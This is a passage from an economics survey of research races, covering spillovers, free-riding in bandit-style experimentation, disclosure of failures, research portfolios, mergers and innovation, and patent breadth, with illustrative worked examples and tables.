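Suppose that a share s of the prize P goes to the other firm, whether or not that firm did any research. A firm deciding whether to continue counts only the part it would keep, so its exit belief rises from c/(HP) to

$$\frac{c}{H(1-s)P}.$$

The next table applies this to the engine example, with a starting belief of 80 percent, a hazard rate of 1 and a prize of 1.2 billion dollars. The figures are illustrative calculations, not study findings.

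| | Exit belief, cost 0.2 | Success probability, cost 0.2 | Exit belief, cost 0.8 | Success probability, cost 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm or two rivals, no leak | 17% | 76% | 67% | 40% |
| One firm or two rivals, a quarter of the prize leaks | 22% | 74% | 89% | 0% |
| Joint venture that directs both laboratories | 17% | 76% | 67% | 40% |
| Joint venture that splits the prize equally and lets each firm choose its own effort | 33% | 70% | none | 0% |

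When research is cheap, the leak causes a loss of less than two percentage points. When research is expensive, the leak keeps the firms from starting the project, because they would need to be 89 percent sure of the engine and are only 80 percent sure. At that cost, any leak of more than a sixth of the prize would stop them.

Even if only one firm is assigned the research, the other can still copy the engine. The single firm reaches 76 or 40 percent only if the law also protects it from copying. A larger prize would work too. At 1.6 billion, the discoverer would keep 1.2 billion and behave as if the other firm couldn't copy the engine.

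Two rivals have the same exit belief as one firm, but they may take much longer to reach it. If a firm can count on its rival to carry on, its own research mainly affects who makes the invention and hardly affects whether anyone does. With a quarter leaking, the winner gets 0.9 billion and the loser 0.3 billion, so winning is worth 0.6 billion more than losing. At a cost of 0.2 billion, that difference no longer justifies research once belief has fallen to about 33 percent, which takes the two firms roughly a year. By then they have had a 70 percent chance of success. Each firm would still continue if it were on its own, but it would rather leave the work to its rival, so raising the chance of success by the last four percentage points, to 74 percent, may take many years.

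*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu 2023) shows that, in general, researchers give up too early if a breakthrough makes the losers better off and carry on too long if it makes them worse off. The size of the winner's reward doesn't affect this, because a larger reward gives both the researchers and the planner a reason to continue. Adding researchers makes either error larger.

The losing firm is worse off when the winner's new product takes customers from its old one. Suppose that the winner gains 1.5 billion dollars and its rival loses 0.3 billion, for a combined gain of 1.2 billion. At a research cost of 0.8, a joint venture would stop when its belief fell to 67 percent, as before, and would succeed 40 percent of the time. Two rivals would continue until their belief fell to between 53 and 44 percent, depending on how long each expects the other to persist, and would succeed 57 to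 64 percent of the time. The extra research lowers the firms' combined profit. But if society values the engine at 2.4 billion, a planner would want a success probability of 70 percent, and the rivals come closer to that than the joint venture.

According to Das and Klein, Besanko and Wu's *The Impact of Market Structure and Learning* (2013) similarly finds that firms do too much research when one firm's success hurts the other.

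The last row of the table shows that a joint venture can also have a free-riding problem. If the partners split the prize equally but each decides how hard to work, whoever makes the discovery gives up half of the prize to the other. Wu shows that partners can avoid this by paying the discoverer more than the others, which requires knowing who made the breakthrough but not how hard each partner worked. If they can't tell who made it, they can divide the reward according to each partner's effort at the moment of the breakthrough.

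In Wu's model the others must still receive something, because a breakthrough ends their income from the old technology. In the engine race a loser merely stops paying for research, so the right payment to the loser is zero. These contracts work for partners with equal ability. If one partner gets more from each hour of research, a bonus that suits that partner gives the others the wrong incentive.

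Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's 1988 argument for joint ventures, the best known in economics, also depends on spillovers. Belleflamme (2013) summarizes its main lesson. When spillovers are large, a firm gains little advantage over its competitor by investing and is tempted to rely on the competitor's efforts, so cooperation raises research spending. When spillovers are small, cooperation usually lowers spending because neither firm needs to keep ahead of the other any longer.

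### Waiting for someone else to find out

Free-riding can also occur when firms share information but not profit. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) study this case in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. The "bandits" are slot machines, an old metaphor in statistics for options whose payoffs a player can learn only by trying them. Each firm chooses between a safe option that brings a known income and a risky one that may be worthless. The risky option is good for all the firms or for none, every firm sees what the others do and earn, and one firm's success takes nothing from the others.

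Suppose two manufacturers sell in different countries, and each earns 100 million dollars a year from its old product. If a new product works, a firm selling it would receive a 250-million-dollar order every two years on average, or 125 million a year. If it doesn't work, it brings in nothing. Once either firm receives an order, both know that the product works, and both switch to it for good.

A firm on its own keeps trying the new product even when it expects to lose money in the short run, because it may discover something that pays for years. Let w be the yearly income from the old product, g the yearly income from a new product that works, H the rate at which orders arrive and r the interest rate. A long draft of the paper, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), derives the belief at which a single firm gives up and the lower belief at which two cooperating firms do:

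$$p_1=\frac{rw}{(r+H)(g-w)+rw},\qquad p_2=\frac{rw}{(r+2H)(g-w)+rw}.$$

The formulas differ only by the 2 in the second, which appears because the cooperating firms count the benefit of a discovery to both of them, while a single firm counts only its own. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a single firm gives up at 40 percent and the cooperating firms at 27 percent.

Two firms that act separately stop trying the new product when belief falls to 40 percent, just as the single firm does. As belief approaches that point, each firm prefers to keep selling the old product and let its rival try the new one, because the rival would share any good news. In the equilibrium where both firms behave alike, each therefore tries the new product only part of the time. When belief has fallen to 60 percent, each spends about 14 percent of its time on the new product. At 50 percent, each spends less than 3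 percent.

The next table applies the draft's formulas to this example with a starting belief of 80 percent.

| | Belief at which trials stop | Eventual success probability | Time needed for a 60% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 40% | 67% | 2.8 years |
| Two firms acting separately and alike | 40% | 67% | over 9 years |
| Two firms in a joint venture | 27% | 73% | 1.4 years |

The number of competing firms therefore does not affect how much research they do in total. It affects only the speed, and here the second firm slows the research. The two firms never formally give up, but they spend less and less time on the new product as their belief approaches 40 percent without reaching it. In a footnote, the 2003 draft compares this to a joint academic paper on which each co-author works less and less without ever withdrawing.

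The firms do better if they take turns, with one trying the new product while the other waits. As long as the belief is above 40 percent, at least one of them is working, so they are at least as fast as a single firm. If they agree on a limited number of turns, the firm with the last turn has no reason to continue past the point where it would stop on its own. If the turns become shorter and shorter without end, there is no last turn, and the firms can keep going almost to the 27 percent belief at which a joint venture would stop. They still get there more slowly than the joint venture, which uses both laboratories all the time.

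In an earlier model, Bolton and Harris (1999) found an effect that works against free-riding. A firm may do more research now because a good result will encourage others to do research later, and the firm can learn from their results. This effect doesn't arise in the manufacturers' example because the first order settles the question, so the firm has nothing left to learn from others.

Free-riding in these models also depends on the assumptions about how firms respond to each other. Keller and colleagues let a firm's choice depend only on the current belief. Hörner, Klein and Rady, in *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games*, allow more flexible strategies and show that firms can then do the efficient amount of research if their results arrive partly as a continuous stream of small gains and losses. Wu notes that free-riding remains when news comes only as a single decisive breakthrough, as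 with the engine.

*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack) finds that when results are public, two firms stop at the same point as a single firm would, even if a mediator helps them coordinate. The outcome can change if the firms see each other's choices but not each other's results. A firm that continues may then appear to have succeeded, which may lead its rival to continue too. *Bandits in the lab* (2021) tested how people behave in Keller and colleagues' model.

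Firms with a valuable old product have the most to lose by trying a new one. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) find that the firm with the better safe option experiments less, and they suggest that this is one reason new technologies often come from start-ups rather than market leaders.

In the engine race, winner-take-all removes the incentive to wait, because a firm that waits may not learn that the engine is possible until its rival has won the prize. Das and Klein show that rewarding the winner too strongly can also slow research. In their race between an established method and an innovative one, if the winner keeps nearly all of the reward, the firm that is weaker at the innovative method keeps trying it for too long, because its failures discourage the stronger firm and so improve the weaker firm's chance of winning. If the winner keeps only half, the weaker firm switches to the established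 method too early.

The breakthrough comes soonest when the winner's share is (r + k)/(r + 2k), where r is the interest rate and k is the hazard rate of the established method. With an interest rate of 10 percent and a hazard rate of 0.2, the share is 60 percent. Two rivals under such a moderate patent are faster than a cartel, though the cartel earns more. When the firms are equally able, the strength of the patent makes no difference, and the rivals do exactly what the cartel would.

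### When sharing results doesn't help

Firms can learn from each other's results, which may be a reason for governments to require publication, but publication also changes how firms race. In 2015, the World Health Organization called for the publication of all clinical trial results, including negative ones.

*Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) analyzes firms that are deciding when to invest in a project. Firms spend nothing while they wait, but waiting delays any profit. If the project is bad, each firm eventually observes a failure that proves it, so a firm grows more confident the longer it sees no failure. The first firm to invest pays the whole cost and gets the whole revenue if the project is good. When a firm observes a failure, its rivals may or may not find out.

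If failures stay private, a firm that is first to invest has reason to worry that its rivals may have held back because they know the project is bad, so firms wait longer. If failures are public, this worry disappears and firms learn faster, but they also invest sooner to avoid being beaten. For identical firms, Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that these effects cancel exactly. Every firm invests at the point where its expected profit is zero, so total profit is zero whether failures are public or private.

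Suppose a project costs 60 million dollars, has an even chance of being good and brings in 100 million if it is. A firm detects a bad project at a rate of 0.8 a year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The next table applies the paper's formulas to 100 such projects, 50 good and 50 bad.

| | When the firms invest | Good projects carried out | Bad projects carried out | Expected profit per project |
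|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, failures public | after 3 months | 50 | 33 | 0 |
| Two rivals, failures private | from 6 months on | 50 | 33 | 0 |
| One firm | after 3.3 years | 50 | 4 | 12.8 million |
| Joint venture that shares all results | after 2 years | 50 | 2 | 15.4 million |

Every good project goes ahead in all four cases, so the arrangements differ only in how fast they move and how much they waste on bad projects. The rivals are much faster but put money into two-thirds of the bad projects. A single firm avoids most of this waste, and a joint venture avoids even more and moves sooner. Publishing failures therefore raises profits only for firms that have stopped competing.

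The rivals' zero profit does not include other people's gains from the project. If society benefits far more from a good project than the firms do, early investment may be better for society, and publishing failures encourages it. If a bad project harms others, as an unsafe product might, keeping failures private may be better because the firms then wait longer to invest.

If one firm publishes more of its failures than the other, the secretive firm learns more than it reveals. It can wait longer without fear that its less informed rival will invest first, and this restores some profit. In the example above, without discounting, total profit is 6.7 million dollars if one firm publishes every failure and the other none, and 3.3 million if one publishes half and the other none. In the second case, a rule that raises both rates by 50 percentage points, so that one firm publishes every failure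 and the other half, reduces the total to 2.7 million. A rule that makes both firms publish every failure reduces it to zero.

Such a rule does the most harm when the loser gets nothing. If a firm that invests second earns a reasonable profit, more publication can raise welfare. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend that governments soften winner-take-all competition before promoting openness. They also find that a moderate payment for publishing failures works better than a large one, which leads both firms to publish everything. With a moderate payment, the firms often adopt different policies.

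Their result does not transfer directly to the engine race, where firms pay for every month of research and may quit before finding an engine even though one is possible. Publishing results can raise the chance of success in the engine race, as it does in Song and Zhao's race when research is expensive.

### Know-how that speeds up the rival

Know-how differs from news about feasibility because it makes a rival's own research more productive. In the race for a COVID-19 vaccine, Oxford-AstraZeneca and Janssen relied on viral vectors, a technology that doctors had already used against Ebola. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA, which needed more basic research but allowed faster development. Kim and Poggi use this example for a model in which each of two firms can develop a product directly with the old technology or first look for a new one that would speed up development. Both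 firms know that the product is feasible and profitable, so neither quits, and secrecy can affect only speed and cost.

Suppose development takes five years on average with the old technology and one year with the new one, and finding the new one takes two and a half years. A firm working alone should look for the new technology first, since the two steps take three and a half years together. With two firms, the best plan is for both to look for it and to share it as soon as either finds it. The two steps then take 1.75 years on average.

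If the firms keep their discoveries secret, each has to find the new technology itself, and the average time rises to 2.1 years. If each firm's research costs 1 a year, total spending averages 3.5 for a single firm, 3.5 for two firms that share, and 4.2 for two that don't. A joint venture is therefore twice as fast as a single firm at no extra cost, as long as the firms don't have to pay for a second laboratory.

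Rivals can do equally well without a joint venture if the first to find the new technology patents it and sells the other a license. The license creates a joint gain that they can share. But the rival learns from the patent application that it is behind, so it knows to stop searching and develop the product at once with the old technology. This gives it a better alternative to buying the license, which lowers the fee. If the discoverer stays silent, the rival may keep searching for a technology that the discoverer already has.

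The law affects this choice through prior-use rights, which let a firm that was already using an invention continue after someone else patents it. Where these rights are strong, a rival's later patent does little harm to a firm with a secret technology. Suppose that they always protect the secretive firm in the example. If the product is worth 20, patenting and licensing the technology is worth 16.5 to the discoverer and secrecy 16.3, so it patents. If the product is worth 40, patenting is worth 33.2 and secrecy 33.4, so it keeps the technology secret. The discoverer switches from patenting to secrecy at a product value of 29.

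The license fee grows more slowly than the value of the product because part of it reflects the research costs that a license saves, which don't rise with that value. A larger prize therefore makes secrecy relatively more attractive. In this example, though, if prior-use rights succeed no more than three-quarters of the time, the discoverer patents the technology however large the prize is. Kim and Poggi conclude that a larger prize can speed up innovation at first and slow it down later, and suggest that policymakers consider this when weighing market power and prior-use rights.

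Early patents can also slow research. Llambias and Murphy (2026), in *Research Races*, study a race in which a major innovation needs two breakthroughs and a firm can patent the first one separately. The patent lets the rival catch up, which speeds up work on the second breakthrough if it is valuable enough for both firms to pursue. If the second breakthrough is worth little to them, the firm that made the first may collect its reward and stop there.

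Llambias and Murphy find that the best patent fee depends on how profits are split between the two stages of research. If the complete innovation is valuable enough, low fees bring it sooner, because firms invest more and reveal their first results early. If the second stage brings little profit, a higher fee helps, because a firm that has to pay for each patent has a reason to finish both stages and file once. Research subsidies can partly replace the higher fee, but they cost the government money.

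## Same approach or different ones, and what a merger does

In most of the races so far, both firms test the same idea, so it works for both or for neither. But two firms may try different ideas. If one builds the supersonic engine around a new alloy and the other around a new cooling system, the failure of one design is weaker evidence against the other.

### How much a second approach adds

Let p be each team's chance of success and k the correlation between their results. The correlation is 1 if the teams always succeed or fail together, and 0 if their results are independent. The probability that at least one team succeeds is

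$$1-(1-p)^2-k\,p(1-p).$$

The second team therefore raises the chance that at least one team succeeds by p(1 − p)(1 − k). If each team has a 50 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 75 percent of the time with independent approaches and 50 percent of the time with identical ones, the same as one team alone.

The next table compares what a second team adds with what it can expect to win. The prize and the invention's value to society are both 100. If both teams succeed, each is equally likely to win the prize.

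| Approaches | Correlation | Chance that at least one team succeeds | Value the second team adds | Second team's expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 50% | 0 | 25 |
| Partly alike | 0.5 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 31.25 |
| Independent | 0 | 75% | 25 | 37.5 |
| Exactly one will work | −1 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

If both firms use the same approach, the second would pay up to 25 for a laboratory that adds nothing. A company that owned both laboratories would not open the second one, however little it cost. The gap between the second laboratory's private and social value closes as the approaches diverge, because a team that succeeds only when its rival fails takes nothing from the rival.

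In the engine example with a research cost of 0.8 billion dollars a year, a single design succeeds 40 percent of the time, whether one firm or two work on it. Suppose there are two designs, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being feasible, and each firm takes one. Each design then has a 40 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. A single firm with one laboratory could also reach 64 percent by trying both designs in turn, though it would take longer. Having two firms therefore raises the chance of success only if a single firm would not have tried the second design.

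Two laboratories may also affect each other's speed. In *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races*, Müller and Upmann (2026) drop the usual assumption that two firms are exactly twice as fast as one. If two firms are less than twice as fast, a follower gains little by entering, so each firm hurries to be first. If the firms' efforts complement each other strongly enough, the advantage of moving first disappears and both invest at the same time.

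Complementary research can also make firms persist longer. At a research cost of 0.4 billion, a single firm quits the engine project when its belief falls to 33 percent, and it succeeds 70 percent of the time. If two firms were three times as fast as one, each would have a hazard rate of 1.5 and would stay until belief fell to 22 percent, which raises the success probability to 74 percent. If they were only one and a half times as fast, they could not both make money once belief fell below 44 percent. One would then quit and the other would continue alone at its normal speed, so the success probability would still be 70 percent.

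### Which approach rivals choose

Society generally gains from running several projects on any problem worth pursuing, because the outcome of each is uncertain. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The simple economics of research portfolios*, make this point and criticize earlier models, including Loury's, for assuming that the risks of different projects are independent. Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *The innovation theory of harm*, credit them with first showing that competing firms choose projects that are too similar.

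Suppose a firm's rival is using a standard approach that works half the time. The firm can copy it or, at the same cost, try an unrelated approach that works 30 percent of the time. With a prize of 100, copying brings an expected 25. The unrelated approach brings the whole prize in the 15 percent of cases where only it works, and half the prize in the 15 percent where both work, for an expected 22.5. The firm therefore copies, and the chance that anyone succeeds stays at 50 percent instead of rising to 65 percent. A company that owned both laboratories would try the unrelated approach in the second one, because it would win the prize whichever laboratory succeeded.

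Rivals may do better if they can watch each other and switch projects. *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure* (Chatterjee and Evans, 2004) analyzes a race in which two firms choose between two research projects in every period and see each other's past choices. If the projects differ only in their probability of being the right one, the firms choose as a planner would. Both may start on the likelier project, but this wastes nothing if they cover it twice as fast and move on when failures have made the other equally promising. If the projects also differ in cost, the firms may duplicate each other's work too much or too little. They probably duplicate too much because each firm ignores its rival's loss when it wins, so it will pay more than a planner would to work on the likelier project.

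In *Duplicative search*, Matros and Smirnov (2016) model two rivals looking for a treasure hidden on an island. In each period, each rival decides how much of the remaining ground to search. If they can't avoid searching the same places, they spend so much that neither can expect a profit. If they have even a limited ability to coordinate and the island is small enough, they search all of it and both expect a profit.

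When firms choose among many approaches, a merger can reduce variety as well as duplication. In the main model of *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), exactly one approach will work, all are equally likely to be the right one, and they differ only in cost. Every firm that tries the right one gets the innovation, and firms without it can't compete. Firms prefer cheap approaches, but a firm earns less if a rival has the same innovation. In equilibrium, more firms therefore develop the cheap approaches than the expensive ones.

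Suppose there are ten approaches, which cost from 1 to 10 million dollars. Two firms each earn 15 million from an old product. A firm that alone has the new product would earn 100 million, which is 85 million more. If both had it, each would earn 25 million. Being the only firm to try an approach is worth a tenth of the 85 million gain, or 8.5 million, so together the firms try the eight cheapest. Trying an approach that the rival is also trying is worth 2.5 million, so both firms try the two cheapest.

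If the firms merge and the merged company earns 45 million from the old product, each approach is worth a tenth of 55 million, or 5.5 million, to it. It therefore tries the five cheapest, once each, which eliminates duplication but lowers the chance of success from 80 to 50 percent.

The merged company tries fewer approaches because it has more to lose from replacing its old product. If neither firm had an old product, the merged company would try the same range of approaches as the two rivals. Letina also notes that a merger need not reduce variety if it lowers research costs, and that some duplication is useful because it leaves consumers with two sellers. In a large class of markets for identical goods, firms invest in too few approaches to improving their production processes. Letina therefore recommends subsidies for projects with high costs and high potential payoffs.

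Reducing research can also help consumers if firms were concentrating on the wrong project. In *Mergers and innovation portfolios*, Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar (2022) study firms that divide investment among projects that differ in profitability and social value. A merger leads them to invest less in the most profitable project. Consumers gain if firms capture a larger share of that project's social value than of the alternative's, and lose if they capture a smaller share.

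### One owner of both laboratories

Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017), in *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation*, find that merging firms always cut their research if the merger brings no savings. In their model, firms with one laboratory each try to discover the same new product. Each firm chooses its spending before anyone knows the results, and that spending determines its chance of success. A firm that succeeds alone earns the whole profit, and if two firms succeed, each earns at most half of it.

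A firm whose rival also succeeds still earns something by taking sales from that rival. After a merger, those sales would come from the company's other laboratory, so a second success is worth nothing to the company. The merged company therefore spends less in each laboratory. Firms outside the merger respond by spending more, but if there are few of them, the probability that nobody makes the invention still rises. Consumers lose in any case, because they have fewer sellers to choose from when both laboratories succeed.

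The European Commission relied heavily on this theory in its decision on the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. But the theory assumes that the merged company spends the same amount in both laboratories. Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, show that the company can sometimes earn more by shutting one laboratory and spending more in the other. It then avoids paying for two successes and can be more likely to get one.

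Suppose a laboratory's chance of success is the square root of its spending in billions of dollars, so that it succeeds half the time if it spends $250 million and always if it spends $1 billion. The next table uses the formulas of Denicolò and Polo, who assume that two successful rivals split the full profit.

| Value of the invention | Two rivals: chance of success | Two rivals: total spending | Merged company, equal spending: chance of success | Merged company, best plan: chance of success | Merged company, best plan: spending |
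|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64% | 0.32 billion | 56% | 56% | 0.22 billion |
| 3 billion | 98% | 1.47 billion | 84% | 100% | 1 billion |

The merged company's best plan depends on whether the invention is worth more than 2 billion. If it is worth less, the company runs both laboratories equally and does less research than the rivals, as Federico and colleagues predict. If it is worth more, the company closes one laboratory and spends a billion in the other, which makes the invention certain.

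The general condition concerns the probability of failure. Since the laboratories' results are independent, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. If each additional dollar in a laboratory cuts its chance of failure by a smaller percentage than the last, the company should spread its money. If each additional dollar cuts it by a larger percentage, the company should concentrate the money in one laboratory. In mathematical terms, the logarithm of the failure probability must be convex for equal spending to be best. If F(R) is the chance of success from spending R, equal spending is best only if

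$$F''(R)\,[1-F(R)]+F'(R)^2<0.$$

Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee this. In the square-root example, returns always diminish, but the condition holds only while each laboratory spends less than 250 million.

The engine race with a single design is a borderline case. If the engine is feasible, each additional month of work cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same percentage, so it makes no difference how the firms divide the months. With two independent designs, each month of work without success makes a design look less promising, so further months on it cut the remaining chance of failure by a smaller percentage. A company that owned both laboratories would then want to try both designs.

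Concentrating research in one laboratory is most attractive if returns do not diminish. In an example from Denicolò and Polo, a firm earns 100 euros from an invention, and each euro of research adds 1.25 percentage points to its chance of success. In one equilibrium, two rivals each spend 32 euros and succeed 40 percent of the time, so at least one succeeds 64 percent of the time. If the merged company put the same 64 euros into one laboratory, its chance would be 80 percent. It would choose to spend 80 euros and be certain of success. There are also equilibria before the merger in which one firm spends 80 euros and the other spends nothing, and in those cases the merger has no effect.

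According to Denicolò and Polo, most studies find that a 10 percent increase in research spending brings 5 to 7 percent more inventions, and returns within a single firm may diminish less than that. They also think firms tend to pursue the same promising ideas, which makes duplication more likely and strengthens the case for a merger. The two sides in this dispute had different interests. Federico and Langus worked for the European Commission, while the consultancy Compass Lexecon and the law firm Baker McKenzie sponsored Denicolò and Polo's research.

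The benefit of closing one laboratory depends on being able to make success certain, or nearly so, by spending more in the other. No amount of spending can do this when the invention may be impossible. If a design has an 80 percent chance of being feasible, the company can't raise its chance of success above 80 percent with that design alone, but adding an independent design with the same chance could raise it to as much as 96 percent. Denicolò and Polo's result is therefore less convincing for a project like the engine if a second design exists.

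### Mergers when nobody knows whether the invention is possible

*The Effect of Mergers on Innovation* (Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2025) adds uncertainty about whether the research can succeed. Two firms work on the same avenue, which may be unable to yield a new product, and see each other's research and results. The first success proves that the avenue can yield one, and either firm can then develop a second product that competes with the first. A merged company runs both laboratories and, in the basic model, earns as much as the two separate firms combined.

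The merger can have three effects:

- Cannibalization: the merged company may not develop the second product, because it would take sales from the first.
- Appropriability: the merged company is more willing to work on the first product, because no rival will follow it into the market, or because it will own the second product too.
- Information: rivals slow down and free-ride as they grow doubtful, as in Keller and colleagues' model. A merged company has nobody to wait for, so it makes the first breakthrough sooner.

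Das and colleagues mention a possible example of such a slowdown, in which Google held back its consumer chatbots until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

The cost of research determines which effects appear. Let V be the value of owning the only product forever. Once there is a second product, the first is worth λV and the second φV. With a hazard rate of 1, an independent firm develops a second product if φV is greater than the yearly research cost c. The merged company does so only if the increase in its total income, (λ + φ − 1)V, is greater than c.

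The next table applies the model to a project with an 80 percent chance of being feasible, a V of 1.2 billion dollars, a research cost of 0.4 billion dollars a year and an interest rate of 10 percent. Das and colleagues' formula for the probability of the first product assumes that the avenue is good, so the table shows the formula's result multiplied by 80 percent.

| How closely the products compete | λ | φ | First product, two rivals | First product, merged company | Who develops a second product |
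|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72% | 73% | Rivals and merged company |
| Closely | 0.6 | 0.4 | 59% | 70% | Rivals only |
| Almost identical | 0.5 | 0.25 | 70% | 70% | Nobody |

When the products compete weakly, the merger helps innovation because it slightly raises the chance of a first product without blocking the second. When the products are almost identical, a second one would not repay its research cost, so the first firm to succeed faces no threat from a follower. The merger then makes no difference, as in the benchmark with public successes.

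The difficult case is in the middle. Each rival expects a follower to take a large part of its profit, so being first is worth only about 0.78 billion. The rivals stop when their belief falls to 51 percent, while the merged company continues until 33 percent. The rivals work at full speed for about seven months, which gives them a 57 percent chance of success, then add the last two percentage points ever more slowly before they stop. In this example, the merger affects the chance of success much more than it affects speed.

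Consumers must weigh this against the loss of the second product. The race delivers both products 59 percent of the time, and the merged company delivers one product 70 percent of the time. Ignoring prices and delays, consumers prefer the race if the second product adds more than about 19 percent to the benefit of the first.

That threshold depends a lot on the starting belief. If the avenue has only a 60 percent chance of being good, the rivals succeed 18 percent of the time and the merged company 40 percent, so consumers prefer the race only if the second product adds over 120 percent of the first one's benefit. At a starting belief of 95 percent, the success rates are 90 and 92.5 percent, and the second product needs to add only about 3 percent. Cannibalization therefore matters more, and the other two effects less, as the firms become more confident. Das and colleagues suggest that competition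 authorities apply an "Innovation Uncertainty Test" and be more lenient while a breakthrough is still speculative.

They also question the usual view that mergers between closer competitors are worse. In their example, with a starting belief of 30 percent, the merger benefits consumers if the two products would compete weakly or very closely, and harms them in between. With a starting belief of 45 percent, it benefits consumers only if the products would compete weakly.

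A merged company that owns both products can usually also raise prices. Das and colleagues find that higher prices hurt consumers once the products are invented but give the company more incentive to develop them. If higher prices make a second product worth more to the merged company than to a rival, cannibalization disappears.

These results depend on both firms researching the same avenue. If the avenues are independent, a firm learns nothing about its own chances from the other's success, and a firm that was about to quit will quit anyway. Near the point of quitting, both of the merger's benefits therefore disappear, because the leader has no follower to fear and the follower has no reason to wait. The merged company may also take longer to develop the second product than competing firms would. However, the model leaves out dead ends that firms hide from each other, which a merger would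 keep them from repeating.

### When both laboratories can succeed

Two 2026 papers return to firms that commit their research budgets at the start, and keep the merged company's spending equal across its laboratories. Even then, the merger may increase research. *Mergers and Investments in New Products* (D'Annunzio, Jullien and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms that create a new market with products that need not be identical. The merger raises research if a second product adds more to the merged company's profit than a competing firm would earn when both succeed. Only the case where the other laboratory succeeds matters, because if it fails, a success is worth the same to an independent firm as to the merged company.

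Suppose one product earns 100 alone, two competing products earn 30 each, and a laboratory pays 100 times the square of its chance of success. Two rivals have a 60 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If they merge and would earn 140 from two products, the second product adds 40, more than the 30 it would earn a rival, and the chance rises to 62 percent. If the merged company would earn only 120 from two products, the second adds 20 and the chance falls to 59 percent.

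D'Annunzio and colleagues find that consumers rarely benefit from a merger, because a company with two products charges more for them. In their simulations of a merger to monopoly, consumers gain only in a small range of cases where the cost of research rises slowly with effort. When two of three firms merge, consumers lose in every simulation.

In *Mergers and R&D Investment* (Moraga-González and Motchenkova, 2026), firms can earn money even when their research fails, because they still have an old product. The merged company must then consider what one laboratory's success is worth when the other laboratory succeeds and when it fails, and a merger can change these two values in opposite directions.

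Suppose two firms each earn 20 from old products. If one improves its product, it earns 70 and its rival earns 10. If both improve, each earns 30. A merged company would earn 60 with two old products, 100 with one improved and 125 with both. When the other laboratory fails, a success adds 50 to an independent firm's earnings but only 40 to the merged company's. When the other laboratory succeeds, a second success adds 20 for the independent firm and 25 for the merged company. The merger therefore raises research only if each laboratory had more than a two-thirds chance of success before it.

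With other profits, the merger may raise research only when success was unlikely, always raise it, or always lower it. Because the effect depends on the market, it is hard to defend a general rule that mergers help or harm innovation. But Moraga-González and Motchenkova find two regularities. A merger that does not let the company raise prices always reduces research, as long as the company keeps both laboratories running. And if the merger brings no savings and each firm has a single product, consumers seldom gain even when research increases.

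### Why the models disagree

The most important difference is whether the laboratories learn of each other's success in time to stop. In Federico and colleagues' model, the laboratories commit all their money before either has a result, so both may end up with the same product, and a merged company cuts its research for that reason. In the engine race, the other laboratory stops as soon as one succeeds, so a company that owned both would be just as likely to succeed as two rivals. In Das and colleagues' model, the merger never lowers the probability of the first breakthrough.

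When firms must commit their budgets in advance, Federico and colleagues disagree with Denicolò and Polo only about whether the merged company spends the same in both laboratories. That depends on how fast the returns to spending diminish, which economists can estimate. The two 2026 papers assume equal spending and reach mixed results because in their models a second success can be worth something to the merged company.

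The models also make different assumptions about how similar the firms' approaches are. A merger looks best when both firms pursue the same idea, because a single company can avoid duplication, free-riding and the fear of a follower. When the ideas differ, these advantages shrink, and a merged company with a profitable old product may drop some of the ideas. For the engine, a ministry would therefore need to find out whether the two firms' designs could fail for different reasons, and whether a single contractor would still pay to try both.

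## The legal debate over one developer or many

After a firm makes a first breakthrough, patent law helps determine how many firms will develop it further. A patent's claims define what nobody else may make or use without permission. Broad claims give the owner control over most later versions of the invention, while narrow claims let rivals go on competing to improve it. Nelson, Gurrea and colleagues (2002), in *The Economics of Innovation*, a survey for the American Bar Association, list four purposes of patents: motivating invention, spreading knowledge of it, helping bring it to market and keeping its further development orderly. The debate over one developer or many is mostly about the last purpose, which assumes that one owner manages development better than competing firms would.

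### One owner, like a mining claim

Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, compares patents to mining claims in the American West. A prospector who found signs of minerals on public land could register an exclusive claim to the plot without showing that the deposit was worth mining. The claim went to the first prospector to find and file, however much a rival had spent.

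In Kitch's view, a patent gives a similar right to a "prospect", a known technical possibility that still needs work. The inventor only has to show a version that works in some sense, so a copying process qualifies even if the copies are illegible. The claims may also cover versions the inventor never built. For example, an American court held that the patent on the diode, a vacuum tube with two elements, covered the later three-element triode, although only the triode could amplify a signal.

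Other firms are unlikely to spend much on improving a patented invention without first making a deal with its owner. The owner can therefore coordinate the search, so that firms share results and don't repeat each other's work. Kitch thinks this coordination matters more in research than in fishing, where each crew can see the other boats. A laboratory can explore an idea in secret and fail, and another laboratory can then repeat the failure without knowing it. Akcigit and Liu later calculated this waste for two drug companies.

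The mining comparison also applies to projects that may fail. There was no sign of oil at the surface, so searchers had to pay for deep drilling before they could claim anything. A 1920 federal law solved this problem by letting the government grant exclusive leases before drilling began. A ministry does much the same when it assigns the engine to one firm before anyone knows whether the engine is feasible.

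As evidence that patents work like mining claims, Kitch lists 50 well-known inventions with the date when each was first patentable and the date of the first commercial product. The gap was 33 years for automatic transmissions, 32 for the zip fastener and 13 for xerography, but only three for the early plastic Bakelite. Kitch admits that the dates are rough. They show that patents often come long before products, but not that the owners coordinated anybody's research in between. A long gap could also mean that the owner did little with the invention.

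Even when claims are broad, firms still compete to be first, and they will spend more to get a claim that covers more.

### Does a race use up the invention's value?

Kitch developed the theory in response to a 1968 article by the economist Yoram Barzel, who compared inventions to fisheries. When anyone may fish, crews catch the fish too early because others will catch whatever they leave. Firms competing for an invention likewise make it too soon.

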